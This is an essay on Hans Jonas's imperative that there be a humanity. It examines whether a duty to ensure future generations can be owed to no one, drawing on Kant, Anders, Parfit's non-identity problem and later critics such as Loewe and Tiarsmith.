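# Hans Jonas's imperative that there be a humanity, and duties to the future owed to no one

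## Jonas's question and the terms needed to follow it

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German and American philosopher whose best-known work argues that people now alive have a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist. Few people reject this claim outright, but it is hard to say to whom the duty is owed. If humanity ended, the people who would have lived later would never exist, and nobody can wrong a person who never exists. Jonas accepted this but held that the duty still stands. His reasons conflicted with much of the moral philosophy of his century, and critics have disputed nearly every step of his argument.

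Jonas grew up in a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach and took his doctorate at Marburg in 1928 under Martin Heidegger, with a thesis on Gnosticism, a religious current of late antiquity. He left Germany in 1933 and moved to Palestine. At the end of the war he returned as a soldier in the British Army's Jewish Brigade and learned that the Nazis had sent his mother to Auschwitz. Heidegger had joined the Nazi Party. According to Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, Jonas never forgave him, and came to wonder what philosophical genius is worth if it doesn't help a person answer the plainest moral questions. From 1955 to 1976 Jonas taught at the New School for Social Research in New York, where his main work was a philosophy of life. It starts from the fact that every organism must keep itself going and so has a stake in its own continuation. Jonas thought that any discussion of his philosophy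 should begin with this work. He turned to ethics late, publishing *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979, when he was 76. The English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, followed in 1984.

### Three premises of earlier ethics

The book's first chapter reworks a lecture that Jonas gave in Los Angeles to a congress of scholars of religion. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) claimed that all earlier ethics assumed that the nature of man and of things had fixed the human condition permanently, that anyone who understood this condition could work out the human good without much difficulty, and that human action, and therefore responsibility, had only a short reach.

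Jonas takes his picture of the old situation from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at man, who ploughs the earth year after year, nets the fish and breaks the horse. But the earth in the poem never tires and the sea never empties. In this picture, nothing people do affects nature as a whole, so they need only cleverness to deal with it. Morality applies only inside the city, where people deal with one another.

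The old commandments reflect the short reach of action. Jonas's examples include "Love thy neighbor as thyself" and Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. In each, the agent and the person affected are alive at the same time. Modern technology removed that limit. Its effects spread across the planet and down the generations, and many of them are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later actors start from a situation the earlier ones never faced. Jonas pointed to the damage that had given rise to the science of ecology and shown people that they could harm the whole biosphere. He held that they were responsible for whatever they had power over. But their ability to predict the results of technology grows more slowly than their ability to produce them.

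Jonas thought the human condition stopped being fixed once people began to apply technology to themselves. His examples in 1972 were slowing ageing, controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes in the brain, and genetically designing future people. He works through the first. If people stop dying, they must also stop having children, or the world will become overcrowded. A society that lengthens life without limit therefore gives up youth, and with it the arrival of people who see the world for the first time. No one had ever had to decide whether that exchange is a good one, because no one had had the choice. An even more basic constant, the presence of human beings in the world, had been "a first and unquestionable given", from which all thinking about obligation started. Now it depends on what people do, and Jonas concluded that they can have an obligation to secure it.

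Once the constants were gone, the good was no longer easy to know. Kant had held that an ordinary person needs neither science nor philosophy to know what is right. Jonas found this understandable while the good stayed the same and people could judge an act by itself or its immediate effects. But ordinary moral knowledge gives no guidance on how long people ought to live, or on what sort of creature ought to come after them. Worse, in his view, the same science that supplied the new powers had led people to regard nature, and then themselves, as empty of value. He told the congress that "we need wisdom most when we believe in it least."

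The claim about *all* earlier ethics is historically too strong. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), already gave the interests of posterity the same weight as those of contemporaries. He judged that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. Jonas may have seen this problem, because the book's first chapter has a section on earlier future-oriented ethics that the lecture lacks. Still, Sidgwick's verdict depends on the assumption that human happiness outweighs human misery. Jonas wanted the generations to continue even if misery persistently outweighed happiness, and he had few obvious predecessors for that claim outside religion.

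### Anders and Jaspers on the bomb

Others had noticed before Jonas that humanity could now end itself. The atomic bomb had made that plain, and two German philosophers had written about it at length in the 1950s.

Günther Anders (1902–1992) had known Jonas since the 1920s, when both attended Edmund Husserl's seminar in Freiburg. In his 1956 essay *Reflections on the H Bomb*, Anders divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. In the second, which he associated with the extermination camps, all men are exterminable. In the third, mankind as a whole is exterminable. He traced the danger to the fact that human beings can now do far more than they can imagine or feel. A person can repent of one murder, but a city full of dead people remains a mere word. Anders therefore thought it urgent to stretch the moral imagination until it matched the power to act. He also argued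 that if nobody were left to remember, the past would perish too, and it would be as if nothing had ever happened. A year later, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he wrote that the "mankind" his readers could now kill included people spread over time as well as over the globe.

Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist turned philosopher, discussed the atomic bomb in a 1956 radio talk and then in a long 1958 book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. He thought humanity's self-destruction was probable, and doubted that treaties would prevent it unless individuals first changed how they lived. Andrén (2019), in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, reads these texts as shifting the meaning of "responsibility" from answering for one's own cause to answering for humankind. *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) recounts that Jaspers nevertheless refused to accept totalitarian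 rule in exchange for safety from the bomb, and held that people may risk even all life for the sake of a life worth living.

Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, reports from the Jonas archive in Konstanz that before Jonas's *Philosophical Essays* came out in 1974, he wrote to Anders to apologise that his arguments were too close to Anders's. Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. Toya (戸谷), in *テクノロジーと想像力* ("Technology and Imagination"), complains that this resemblance has led some readers to treat their views as the same. Anders located the crisis in human capacities that no longer fit together, while Jonas located it in a conception of being from which all value has gone. More imagination alone would not repair that conception.

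Anders and Jaspers mostly asked how humanity could avert an end that they took to be a catastrophe, while Jonas asked why humanity ought to continue at all. Suppose that a last generation, living in reasonable comfort, stops having children by general agreement, and nobody is killed. Has that generation done wrong? The case involves neither the war that Jaspers feared nor the mass murder that Anders feared. Anders's grief over a forgotten past would still apply, but it concerns people who have already lived and gives no direct reason why anyone new should. Jonas pointed out in the lecture that the idea of humanity ending contains no contradiction, so a Kantian test of consistency cannot rule it out.

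### Three questions about future people

Talk of "future generations" tends to mix three questions: how people now alive should treat those who will exist later, whether there should be any such people, and how many there should be. A government deciding how deep to bury nuclear waste faces the first question. It assumes that people will be living above the site in a thousand years and asks what risk it may impose on them. The choice made by the last generation in the example above raises only the second question, because no one will come after them to be treated well or badly.

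Most theories of justice between generations address how future people should be treated and take their existence for granted. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), from which much of the later debate starts, addresses how much each generation should save for the next. The people who choose the savings rule do not know which generation they belong to, but Rawls assumes that generations follow one another. The United Nations' Brundtland Commission similarly defined sustainable development in its 1987 report as meeting present needs without spoiling the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Such principles have a conditional form: *for every person who will exist, leave that person enough*. If no one comes later, the condition applies to nobody, and a generation can end the species without breaking the rule. A theory of savings or pollution can reasonably assume that there will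 be future people, since for most policy questions there plainly will be, but these theories give no reason against a childless end.

Some utilitarians treat the question whether there should be any people as a special case of the question how many there should be. If extra happy lives make the world better, then the second question has an answer, at least in principle, and that answer also settles the first, since zero is one of the possible numbers. Sidgwick reasoned along these lines. For Jonas, the two questions are separate. His duty of existence, the duty to see that there is a humanity in the future, rules out zero but settles little else about numbers. Someone who shares his view can therefore consistently want fewer births. Jonas himself counted overpopulation among the threats to humanity, as Grelz notes.

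Jonas did not always keep the questions apart. In the lecture he called for responsibility "for and to" a distant future, regretted that the unborn have no lobby, and imagined them complaining when the culprits are dead. This language fits the case of people who will inherit a poisoned earth, but not the end of humanity, after which there will be no one to complain. It leaves open what sort of duty people could have broken in that case.

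### Kinds of duty

A man borrows his neighbour's ladder and promises to return it on Saturday. He owes the return to her. She can insist on it, or let him off; if he keeps the ladder, she is the one he has wronged, and he should apologise to her and not to the street at large. A duty of this sort, owed to someone whom its breach wrongs, is a *directed duty*. The neighbour for her part holds a *correlative right*, a right to have the ladder back. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, writing in 1913, treated the duty and the right as a single relation described from its two ends: if A owes something to B, then B has a claim on A, and the other way round. (Philosophers disagree about what makes the neighbour, of all people, the one to whom he owes it.)

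Suppose a woman burns a three-hundred-year-old violin that she owns, on a whim, and that no one has a right to its survival. Many people would say she acts wrongly. If they are right, she had a duty not to burn it that she owed to no one, which is called a *non-directed duty*. One could object that she wronged someone, perhaps the violin's dead maker or violinists not yet born. People who believe in non-directed duties think the act can be wrong even if it wrongs no one.

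Duties also differ in how much choice they leave. A *perfect duty* fixes what a person must do, such as repaying fifty euros on the first of the month. An *imperfect duty* leaves some latitude. For example, a well-off person ought to help people in need, but may choose whom to help, when, and, within limits, how much.

The distinction between perfect and imperfect duties is better kept apart from the one between directed and non-directed duties, since a duty can combine them in any of four ways. People often take "imperfect" and "non-directed" for the same idea, partly because charity is both on the usual view, which holds that the giver has a choice and that no particular person in need has a right to the gift. John Stuart Mill added to the confusion in *Utilitarianism* (1861) by defining duties of imperfect obligation as those to which no right corresponds.

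| | Perfect: no choice about what to do | Imperfect: some choice about when, how or how much |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | Returning the neighbour's ladder on Saturday | Giving one's own child time and attention: neglect wrongs the child, though no particular hour is due |
| **Non-directed** | Not burning the old violin | Giving to people in need, on the usual view of charity |

Confusing a duty owed to no one with an imperfect duty would damage Jonas's case. His duty of existence is owed to no one, because a generation that leaves no successors wrongs no successor. A reader who therefore calls it "imperfect" will treat it like charity, which people may practise when and how their other projects allow. The duty not to burn the violin allows no such latitude, although nobody can claim its performance. Jonas words his imperative partly as an equally strict prohibition against destroying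 the conditions for human life to continue. Whether the duty also demands positive effort, and from whom, is harder to say, and some latitude there looks difficult to avoid.

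## What the imperative says and what it requires

In his 1972 lecture Jonas worded the imperative four times, and he joined the versions with "or", as if any of them would do:

- Act in such a way that the effects "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
- Act in such a way that the effects "are not destructive of the future possibility of such life".
- "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
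- When you choose now, include "the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will".

Jonas repeated all four formulations in the 1979 book. Loewe (2020) correctly notes in *El deber procreativo de Jonas y el problema de la no-identidad* that they do not fully coincide.

The version about permanence tests the effects of an action, and the word "genuine" means that bare biological survival is not enough to pass. The version about possibility is a prohibition and is easier to obey, since a person can leave a possibility open without doing anything to realise it. The version about conditions drops "genuine" and covers what human life depends on, such as a habitable planet. The German verb that Theis (2019) quotes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* is *gefährden*, to endanger, so people can break this rule by creating a risk, even if nothing goes wrong. The version about the will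 requires people to make the wholeness of Man one of their aims, though they may have others.

These differences matter if a generation agrees to have no children and so becomes the last. Its members leave the earth as habitable as they found it, so they damage none of the external conditions for human life. Until they are too old to have children, they haven't destroyed the possibility of human life either. If Jonas had offered only the two prohibitions, they could claim to have obeyed him for most of their lives. But their choice is incompatible with the permanence of human life, and none of them is aiming at humanity's future. As Loewe points out, Jonas wants there to be future people, not just a present that leaves room for them.

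### The economic version

Jonas had used much of this phrasing before, about the economy. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (Tiarsmith 2013) traces the imperative to an essay in which Jonas answered Adolph Lowe, an economist and a colleague at the New School. On Jonas's reading, Lowe held that the economy's built-in purpose is to provide people with the physical goods they need. While goods were scarce, need drove economic behaviour so reliably that economists could make predictions somewhat as physicists do. Once technology more or less guarantees those goods, a society can pursue many optional goals, which economic theory cannot rank. Lowe concluded that economists must get their goals from political or social philosophy.

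Jonas replied that economists already had a standard of their own, which he derived from two biological facts. The first is metabolism. Organisms live by constantly exchanging material with their surroundings, so human beings have needs, and economists base their familiar principle of self-interest on those needs. But need alone doesn't make an economy, since Robinson Crusoe has needs and no economic life. Jonas thought the second fact, reproduction, supplied what was missing. People have children, so they care about needs that are not their own and that will continue after they die. He drew a principle of responsibility from this concern.

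*Introducing Environmental Ethics into Economic Analysis* (Bazin, Ferrari and Howarth, 2021) quotes three wordings of that principle. People should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of an economic order", and "not destructive of the possibility of economic life in the future". They should not compromise the conditions for "an indefinite continuation of some viable economy". If human life replaces the economy, these become three of the four wordings of 1972. The replacement raises the standard a good deal, because a society of slaves could have a viable economy, and so could a population that had lost all capacity to question its orders. Nothing in the economic wordings corresponds to "genuine" or to the wholeness of Man.

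Tiarsmith rejects the derivation. He imagines Crusoe washing ashore with twenty other men. They could divide up the island and trade, and they would have a simple economy without any prospect of children. So reproduction is not what makes an economy. Jonas could answer that the sailors' economy will die with them and that he was asking for a permanent one. But then he needs a reason why an economy ought to be permanent, and the appeal to reproduction was supposed to supply it. Tiarsmith also objects that metabolism and reproduction underlie everything people do, good or evil, and so cannot be used to distinguish the two. In the later book, Jonas tried to answer this second objection by arguing that nature itself contains value.

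### The comparison with Kant

Jonas introduced the four wordings by contrasting them with Kant's best-known principle, which tells a person to act only on a rule that he could will as a universal law. Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and considers promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, no one would believe them, and the man could not get his loan. He therefore cannot consistently will his rule as a law for all, so acting on it is wrong.

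On Jonas's reading, this is a test of logic. It presupposes a community of rational agents and checks whether they could all follow a given rule without contradiction. Jonas argued that no such contradiction arises if present people secure their happiness by making later people unhappy or by preventing them from existing. None arises in the reverse case either, where some people now alive must die for the sake of later generations. The two sacrifices are logically alike, although the series of generations can end in the first case and continues in the second. Any obligation to continue the series must come from outside it, and Jonas said that its grounding could only be metaphysical.

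Jonas may have dismissed Kant too quickly. Kant also recognised rules that everyone could follow without contradiction but that no rational person could will, and he derived imperfect duties from them. Loewe also mentions Onora O'Neill, a contemporary Kantian, who argues that people cannot consistently universalise a rule of destroying the environment.

Loewe starts from Kant's demand that people treat one another as ends and never merely as means, and applies it to three generations, A, B and C. A overlaps with B, and B with C, but A and C never meet. A chooses an energy policy that will make the earth uninhabitable before C can be born. Because C will never exist, the policy cannot be an offence against C. But it takes from B the freedom to have children, which is an offence against B. A Kantian can therefore condemn a generation that imposes extinction on its successors without relying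 on a duty that humanity exist.

The argument depends on B's wanting children, or at least on B's being entitled to choose. If everyone in B freely decides against having children, nobody has overridden anyone's freedom. Loewe accepts this and concedes that Kant's ethics contains no duty to ensure that there are human beings in the future. So Kantians can object to a policy that ends in extinction, and Jonas was wrong if he thought otherwise. But he was right that they have no objection if humanity ends voluntarily, which is the case his imperative was needed for.

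Jonas also differed from Kant on consequences. Kant's universal law is a thought experiment. The man with the false promise asks what would follow if everybody did the same, without supposing that his lie will cause everyone to lie. Jonas was concerned with actions whose effects actually accumulate. One household's coal fire makes no measurable difference to the climate, but a national energy policy kept up for fifty years may change the conditions under which everyone afterwards has to live. He concluded that his imperative applies to public policy and not to private conduct, which has no effects on that scale.

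Applying the imperative to states rather than private conduct fits poorly with its wordings, which tell "you" what to do with "your" action and "your" will. A state is not a single person with a will, and Jonas did not explain in the lecture how its duty passes to citizens or officials. However, he set private conduct aside for a causal reason, so his argument would still apply to a private person who, acting alone, could release a disease that killed everybody.

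### Existence and essence

Jonas wanted to protect both the existence of human beings and what he called their essence. *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* (de Oliveira, 2025) quotes the German preface to the book, where Jonas writes that the concern is with physical survival as well as "the integrity of his essence". The English edition pairs the two similarly. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas forbids anyone to stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". A nuclear war could destroy both, but a government that permanently drugged its citizens into obedience could destroy their essence, in Jonas's sense, while keeping them all alive and healthy.

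De Oliveira takes the essence to be freedom and, above all, responsibility. Jonas thought that people learn what belongs to it mainly by seeing it threatened, much as they would know little about the sanctity of life if nobody ever killed. In the lecture he asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them willing to learn, and he imagined people made happy by brain stimulation rather than by anything in their lives. He accepted relieving a sick person's distress, but he worried about going from helping patients to making people easier to manage. He thought each such shortcut moved a society further "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems".

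The people treated in this way might not mind. Jonas considered this in the book and wrote that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). He measured the loss by whether future people could still have obligations and live up to them, rather than by what they would want, because an earlier generation could have shaped their wants.

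Jonas used "genuine" to describe human beings as they have always been, capable of greatness and wretchedness, of justice and guilt. He did not think anyone could remove the bad half and keep the humanity. He was answering the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whom he attacks at length in the book. Bloch held that truly human life still lay in the future and that technology and socialism would bring it about. Jonas's view explains a remark in the lecture that otherwise looks perverse, that the generations ought to continue even if immorality persistently outweighs morality. A wicked person is still responsible for what he does, and so still counts as genuinely human. Jonas said in the same lecture that people must secure "the existence of mere candidates for a moral order". He also spoke there of a mankind "worthy of the human name", which sounds like a higher standard, but the talk of candidates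 fits his quarrel with Bloch better.

Loewe doubts that the imperative is definite enough to guide a decision. He reads "genuine human life" as a threshold made up of autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability, and notes that these can be interpreted modestly or ambitiously. On a modest reading the imperative demands very little, since Kant thought a person could be autonomous even in the most abject poverty. On an ambitious reading it might demand something close to equality.

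The phrase settles extreme cases. A population whose rulers have drugged or bred the capacity for responsibility out of it falls below the threshold on any reading. The phrase settles much less about partial and gradual changes. Suppose that a drug makes people slightly less aggressive and slightly less inclined to object to injustice. Jonas did not say in his lecture how much of the second effect would be too much. He declined to give a verdict on the lengthening of life, "in spite of my noticeable bias", and he mostly asked questions about the genetic redesign of human beings, such as who would choose the model and by what standards.

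Some of his later remarks make the line even less clear. De Oliveira shows that Jonas counted a life shared with other species as part of the human image, so that people who impoverish nature also diminish themselves. That may be true, but if every lost species damages the human essence a little, almost any use of land violates the imperative. The imperative gives better guidance if "genuine" refers only to the capacity for freedom and responsibility, and if other losses count against a policy without automatically ruling it out. Even then, people applying it will have to argue about degrees.

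### If unhappiness outweighs happiness

Jonas thought the series of generations should continue despite unhappiness as well as immorality, "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness". In the second chapter of the book translated into Ukrainian as *Pryntsyp vidpovidalnosti*, he defends this view against a conscientious pessimist who expects a terrible future and thinks it irresponsible to have children who will have to live in it. Jonas had often heard émigré couples argue during the Hitler years that one should not bring children into such a world. He thought they were wrong to make the desirability of future people depend on how those people would probably live. For Jonas, it is settled first that there must be people, and the question is then how to give them decent conditions. He even says that the living would not ask their descendants whether they wanted the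 burden of existence, even if they could.

Loewe tests this with a choice between two policies. Under the first, people use natural resources moderately, but two hundred years later their descendants live in constant pain. Under the second, people use resources recklessly, and humanity dies out after two hundred years. Loewe would choose extinction. He argues that Jonas must choose the first policy, because Jonas makes the duty of existence unconditional and puts it before every duty about how people live. Jonas had called it insane to suppose that future humanity would consent to its own non-existence. Loewe replies that people facing such lives could very reasonably consent.

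Jonas has a good answer to the case as Loewe describes it. The imperative protects genuine human life, and creatures in unbroken agony could hardly deliberate, keep a promise or look after anyone. *Pryntsyp vidpovidalnosti* contains a rule to this effect: no condition of future people is permissible if it conflicts with the demand that there be a humanity. Jonas adds that the idea of Man, because it explains why there should be human beings, also determines how they should be. If the reason for having a humanity is that there should be free and responsible beings, then the earthly hell fails to meet the imperative, just as extinction does. Jonas would have to condemn both policies and would have no reason to prefer the one that leads to hell. This reply takes the duty of existence to require people of a certain kind, and not just people of any kind, as Loewe assumes. Jonas's insistence that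 existence comes first partly excuses Loewe's reading, but that reading gives the word "genuine" no role in the imperative.

A less extreme but harder case is one in which generation after generation lives with hunger and painful disease. These people care for their sick, argue about what is fair and punish those who steal food, so they are free and responsible by any standard that Jonas offers. Yet most of them suffer far more than they enjoy, and many wish they had never been born. Jonas cannot use the word "genuine" to exclude their lives from the imperative, and he does not want to, since he says that the series of generations ought to continue in such a case.

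Jonas can at least limit what the claim commits him to. *Pryntsyp vidpovidalnosti* recognises a duty to secure the possibility of happiness for future people, though this comes second to the duty to ensure that they exist. A generation that foresees misery must therefore do everything it can to prevent it, short of ending humanity. It may also leave far fewer descendants, because the imperative does not require humanity to be large. And forecasts of misery are unreliable, since couples who despaired in the 1930s could not know what the 1950s would be like.

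These points make the claim about unhappiness less cruel but do not establish it. Someone who thinks a life is worth creating only if it is good for the person who lives it will still reject the conclusion, and Jonas cannot answer by promising that things will improve, because his claim covers "persistent" unhappiness. The claim therefore depends on whether his metaphysical argument can show that the presence of responsible beings has a value that their own unhappiness cannot cancel.

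### Numbers, growth and having children

The imperative sets no target for population, so a hundred million people would satisfy it as well as ten billion, if either population could continue indefinitely. It does imply a lower limit, since a population can become too small to survive an epidemic or pass on the skills it depends on. It also implies an upper limit, since too many people would ruin the conditions their successors need.

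A population on a finite earth cannot grow forever, or shrink forever without disappearing, so if humanity is to continue indefinitely, its long-run average growth rate must be close to zero. The population could still grow or shrink for centuries. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to about eight million in ten generations, and none of those ten would have ended humanity. People would eventually have to start having more children, but the four wordings do not specify when. They also do not require economic growth or faster technical progress, and either becomes objectionable if it endangers the conditions for human life.

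A smaller population is permissible, but that does not make every way of reaching it permissible. In his criticism of Bloch, Jonas thought that giving the whole world the living standard of the rich countries would exhaust fuels and disturb the climate unless there were far fewer people. He feared that fanatics might use "monstrous measures" to reduce the population.

In *Pryntsyp vidpovidalnosti* Jonas says that the duty of existence includes a responsibility to reproduce, "though not necessarily of each individual", in Loewe's translation from the German. People hold this duty collectively. If a population needs an average of 2.1 children per woman to keep its size, and a quarter of the women have none, the others can make up for it by averaging 2.8. A childless person in such a population does nothing wrong. Jonas thought the urge to reproduce could be relied on, and worried more that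 people might poison their environment through some colossal accumulation of stupidities.

Loewe focuses on the words "not necessarily". A duty that need not fall on each individual may still fall on some. He imagines that only a few people are left and that all of them have become convinced antinatalists, who hold that it is always wrong to bring a person into existence. Since no one else could fulfil the group's duty, it would fall on each of them who was able to have children. Similarly, if a village must keep a lighthouse burning, any villager can decline a turn while others are willing, but the last one left cannot. This does seem to follow from what Jonas wrote. Loewe thinks Jonas must also accept that the last couple may be forced to have a child, but that does not yet follow, because a person can have a duty that nobody is entitled to enforce.

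## Why the duty cannot rest on the rights of future people

If a generation has a duty to leave successors, the obvious people to complain of a breach are those successors, but if the generation breaks the duty there won't be any. Jonas took up this problem in "The Duty to Ensure a Future", a section of the book's second chapter, and concluded that the duty of existence cannot rest on anyone's rights. His argument can be set out in five steps:

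1. Only people who exist at some time can have claims against others.
2. People who will exist in any case can accuse us of spoiling the conditions in which they live.
3. People who never exist cannot accuse anyone of anything, including of having failed to create them.
4. So a generation that leaves no successors violates no successor's rights.
5. If that generation still does wrong, its duty must have some other basis.

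In the passage translated in Harper's *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations*, Jonas says that later people's "unsought existence" entitles them to make a claim against earlier people whose thoughtless and avoidable conduct spoiled the world or the human constitution for them. He holds distant ancestors responsible for these conditions, but not for the fact that later people exist at all. Only their parents have to answer for that, and only if there was a specific reason to doubt the parents' right to have children. (A couple who knew that any child of theirs would die in agony within a year might be one such case.)

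The rights of future people don't apply if no one comes later. Theis quotes Jonas as writing that what does not exist has no claim to existence. Jonas therefore wanted a principle "independent of any idea of a right and therefore also of a reciprocity", as *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes him.

People can have rights without being able to reciprocate. A newborn baby can do nothing for its parents, but it still has a right to be fed. In the same way, the people of 2200 may well have rights against us although they can do nothing for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that this lack of reciprocity may make justice between generations look impossible. A right to come into existence has a different problem, because whenever someone fails to respect it, no one exists to hold it.

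### Counting the complaints

Suppose that ten billion people will live in the twenty-third century if people today use resources moderately. People today could instead choose a policy, *Ruin*, that would make people richer for several generations but leave those ten billion with failed harvests, poisoned water and recurring epidemics. Their lives would be hard, but they would still be glad to be alive.

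Under *Childlessness*, by contrast, every adult freely decides to have no more children, and the children already born agree when they grow up. People store enough food and build enough machinery to look after the last old people. No one suffers neglect, and the earth stays as habitable as it was.

The table below shows the total number of complaints, counting one for each person whom an earlier generation has wronged. It also includes two cases in which people ruin the world and then have few children or none.

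| What people now do | People alive in the twenty-third century | Complaints from them |
|---|---|---|
| Use resources moderately | 10 billion | 0 |
| Ruin the world | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Ruin the world and have few children | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Ruin the world and have no children | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the world intact and have no children | 0 | 0 |

The living have no complaint about Childlessness, since all of them agreed to it and nobody goes without care. If morality consists only of respect for rights, Childlessness is just as good as moderate use.

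In the three rows about ruin, the damage to the earth is the same, but the number of complaints falls as people have fewer children and reaches zero when they have none. Tiarsmith calls this a kind of paradox. We fail in our duties to future people by leaving a depleted world, but we can avoid those duties by depleting the world so badly that nobody can be born into it. A generation that did this by force would violate the rights of living people who wanted children, but if everyone agreed to have none, nobody would have that complaint.

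The zero in the first row is also too optimistic. Any real policy for ten billion people will wrong some of them. A waste store will leak, or an official will approve a pesticide that he ought to have tested. Anyone who wanted to minimise complaints would therefore have to prefer Childlessness to every realistic alternative. Most believers in rights treat them as limits on what a person may do to others, rather than as a total of violations to minimise. But if people could no longer avoid leaving their descendants a world that wronged them, the only sure way to keep within those limits would be to have no descendants. The pessimist whom Jonas opposed reasons in much this way, and Jonas gave this as one reason why the complaints of future people, however justified, could not be the foundation of his ethics.

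Jonas would rank the cases differently. In Ruin there is still a humanity, though people have treated it badly, while in Childlessness there is none. He put the duty about how future people live below the duty to ensure that there are any, because, he says, the first presupposes "future subjects of possible rights". This ranking may be hard to accept, since Ruin has billions of victims and Childlessness has none. But the example only needs to show that something is wrong with Childlessness, and a reader can accept that while thinking Ruin is worse. Someone who counts only rights has to deny that anything is wrong with Childlessness.

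### Descendants who do not complain

People in the ruined world at least know what they have lost. Jonas's other reason for not relying on complaints was that earlier people might have made later people content. Loewe points out that an accusation we expect from future people loses its basis if they accept their lot, or even enjoy it.

As it stands, this argument is too quick, because a right does not lapse when its holder fails to assert it. A thief who robs a sleeping man violates his rights even if the man never notices the loss. Suppose a government puts a drug in the water that makes adults cheerful and obedient. They could run their own lives before the drug, and a defender of rights can say that the government has taken this ability from them, however they now feel about it.

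The reply works less well if the change comes before birth. Suppose the government selects embryos over several generations until everyone is placid, healthy and unable to question an order. None of these people ever had the ability the government has bred out, so it has taken nothing from any of them. It is also unclear whether they have an interest in governing themselves if they cannot form the idea of it, and without that interest they have no complaint about being unable to do so. Jonas worried about genetic design as well as drugs, and his doubt about relying on complaints is strongest here.

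Jonas concluded that happiness was the wrong measure. In a remark quoted in *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, he calls the right of future people to happiness "a precarious criterion", because the concept of happiness is so uncertain. The criterion is also open to abuse, since breeding people who want less might well be easier than providing more.

Jonas wanted to protect the ability of later people to fulfil what he called the "duty to be truly human", although people more often want protection for their rights than for their duties. A being can have duties only if it can understand a demand, weigh it against its own wishes and act on the result. If people now breed that ability out of their descendants, the descendants will no longer be able to have duties, so they will not be failing in a duty.

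In *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) find that Jonas is concerned with both future people's capacity to be truly human and their well-being in the ordinary sense. The capacity has priority because Jonas ties it directly to the duty that there be a humanity, whereas particular duties about well-being only follow from that duty. Jonas would therefore reject a policy that made later people much happier but damaged their ability to take responsibility. He would object less strongly to one that made them poorer but left that ability intact.

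Someone might ask what entitles people now to call their contented descendants degraded, when those descendants may simply have different values, as people today differ from medieval monks. Oliveira (2012) offers a good answer in *Por que uma ética do futuro precisa de uma fundamentação ontológica*. He reads Jonas as trying to keep later people free to make their own choices, not as laying down norms for them. On this reading, the test is whether they *could* object to their way of life, not whether it resembles ours. People who can imagine another way of life, argue about it and reject it are free to be content. The selected population fails the test because they would be just as content with any arrangement.

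### The idea of Man and the question of who is born

So far we have assumed that each of the ten billion people in the ruined world has a complaint. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that any of them does.

A person comes from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these small differences spread. Parfit estimated that within a century or two of a community's choice between two such policies, no one alive there would have existed if it had chosen the other. He called the resulting difficulty the *non-identity problem*.

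Suppose a woman in the ruined world says that people in our time should have used less. If they had, she would never have been born, and somebody else would be living in the better world. She is glad to be alive, so she cannot say that the policy made her worse off. The same is true of everyone around her. If a person has a complaint only when someone has made her worse off, the figure in the second row of the table falls from ten billion to zero, and the figure in the third row falls from one billion to zero.

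Parfit's argument raises a problem for Jonas's remarks about accusation. Jonas thought later people could blame their parents for their existence and their distant ancestors for the conditions they live in, as though these were separate matters. Parfit's argument implies that the ancestors who shaped those conditions also unknowingly determined who would live in them.

The duty of existence avoids this problem because Jonas does not direct it to any of these people. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* quotes him as writing that his imperative makes people responsible to "the Idea of Man" and not, strictly speaking, to any future individuals. By this he means humanity as such, beings who can be free and responsible, whoever they turn out to be. He adds that the idea "demands the presence of its embodiment in the world".

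Suppose the founder of a school left instructions that it must always have pupils. The trustees must ensure that children enrol, but it doesn't matter which ones. If a new bus route brings children from one valley and not from another, the trustees have still followed the instructions. If they close the school, they have broken the instructions, even though no particular child can claim that a place was his. In the same way, a policy that replaces one set of future people with another does not breach the duty of existence, provided that both sets can be free and responsible.

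The comparison fails in one respect, because the trustees owe something to the founder and Jonas's argument has no founder. An idea cannot complain or release anybody from a duty, so being responsible "to" the idea of Man cannot mean that people would wrong it by dying out. Jonas is better read as saying what would fulfil the duty, namely that there be human beings of a certain kind, than as naming a new party to whom people owe it.

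Jonas also has no fixed model of human beings that later people must copy. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux cite a passage in which he says it matters most to "keep open the horizon of possibilities" that comes with the existence of the species. They take him to mean that people should preserve the possibility of further possibilities. The selected population would close off that horizon, though its members would be biologically human.

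Loewe thinks that Jonas's imperative also gives a reason to reject policies like Ruin, although he finds its drawbacks too great. His first reason is that humanity would end after two hundred years, but in his own example people survive the catastrophe and have lives worth living. His second is that these survivors would probably not be living genuinely human lives. That might be true if hunger and disorder had left them unable to do anything but stay alive, but people can be poor, ill and short of water and still keep promises and hold one another responsible.

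The idea of Man addresses only part of the non-identity problem. It explains what is wrong with ending humanity, and with breeding people who can't be responsible, without identifying anyone who is worse off. It does not by itself explain what is wrong with leaving free and responsible people a much poorer world. Jonas recognises duties about future people's well-being, but to defend those duties he would need either an account of how poverty damages the capacity for responsibility or an answer to Parfit that gives later people grounds for complaint.

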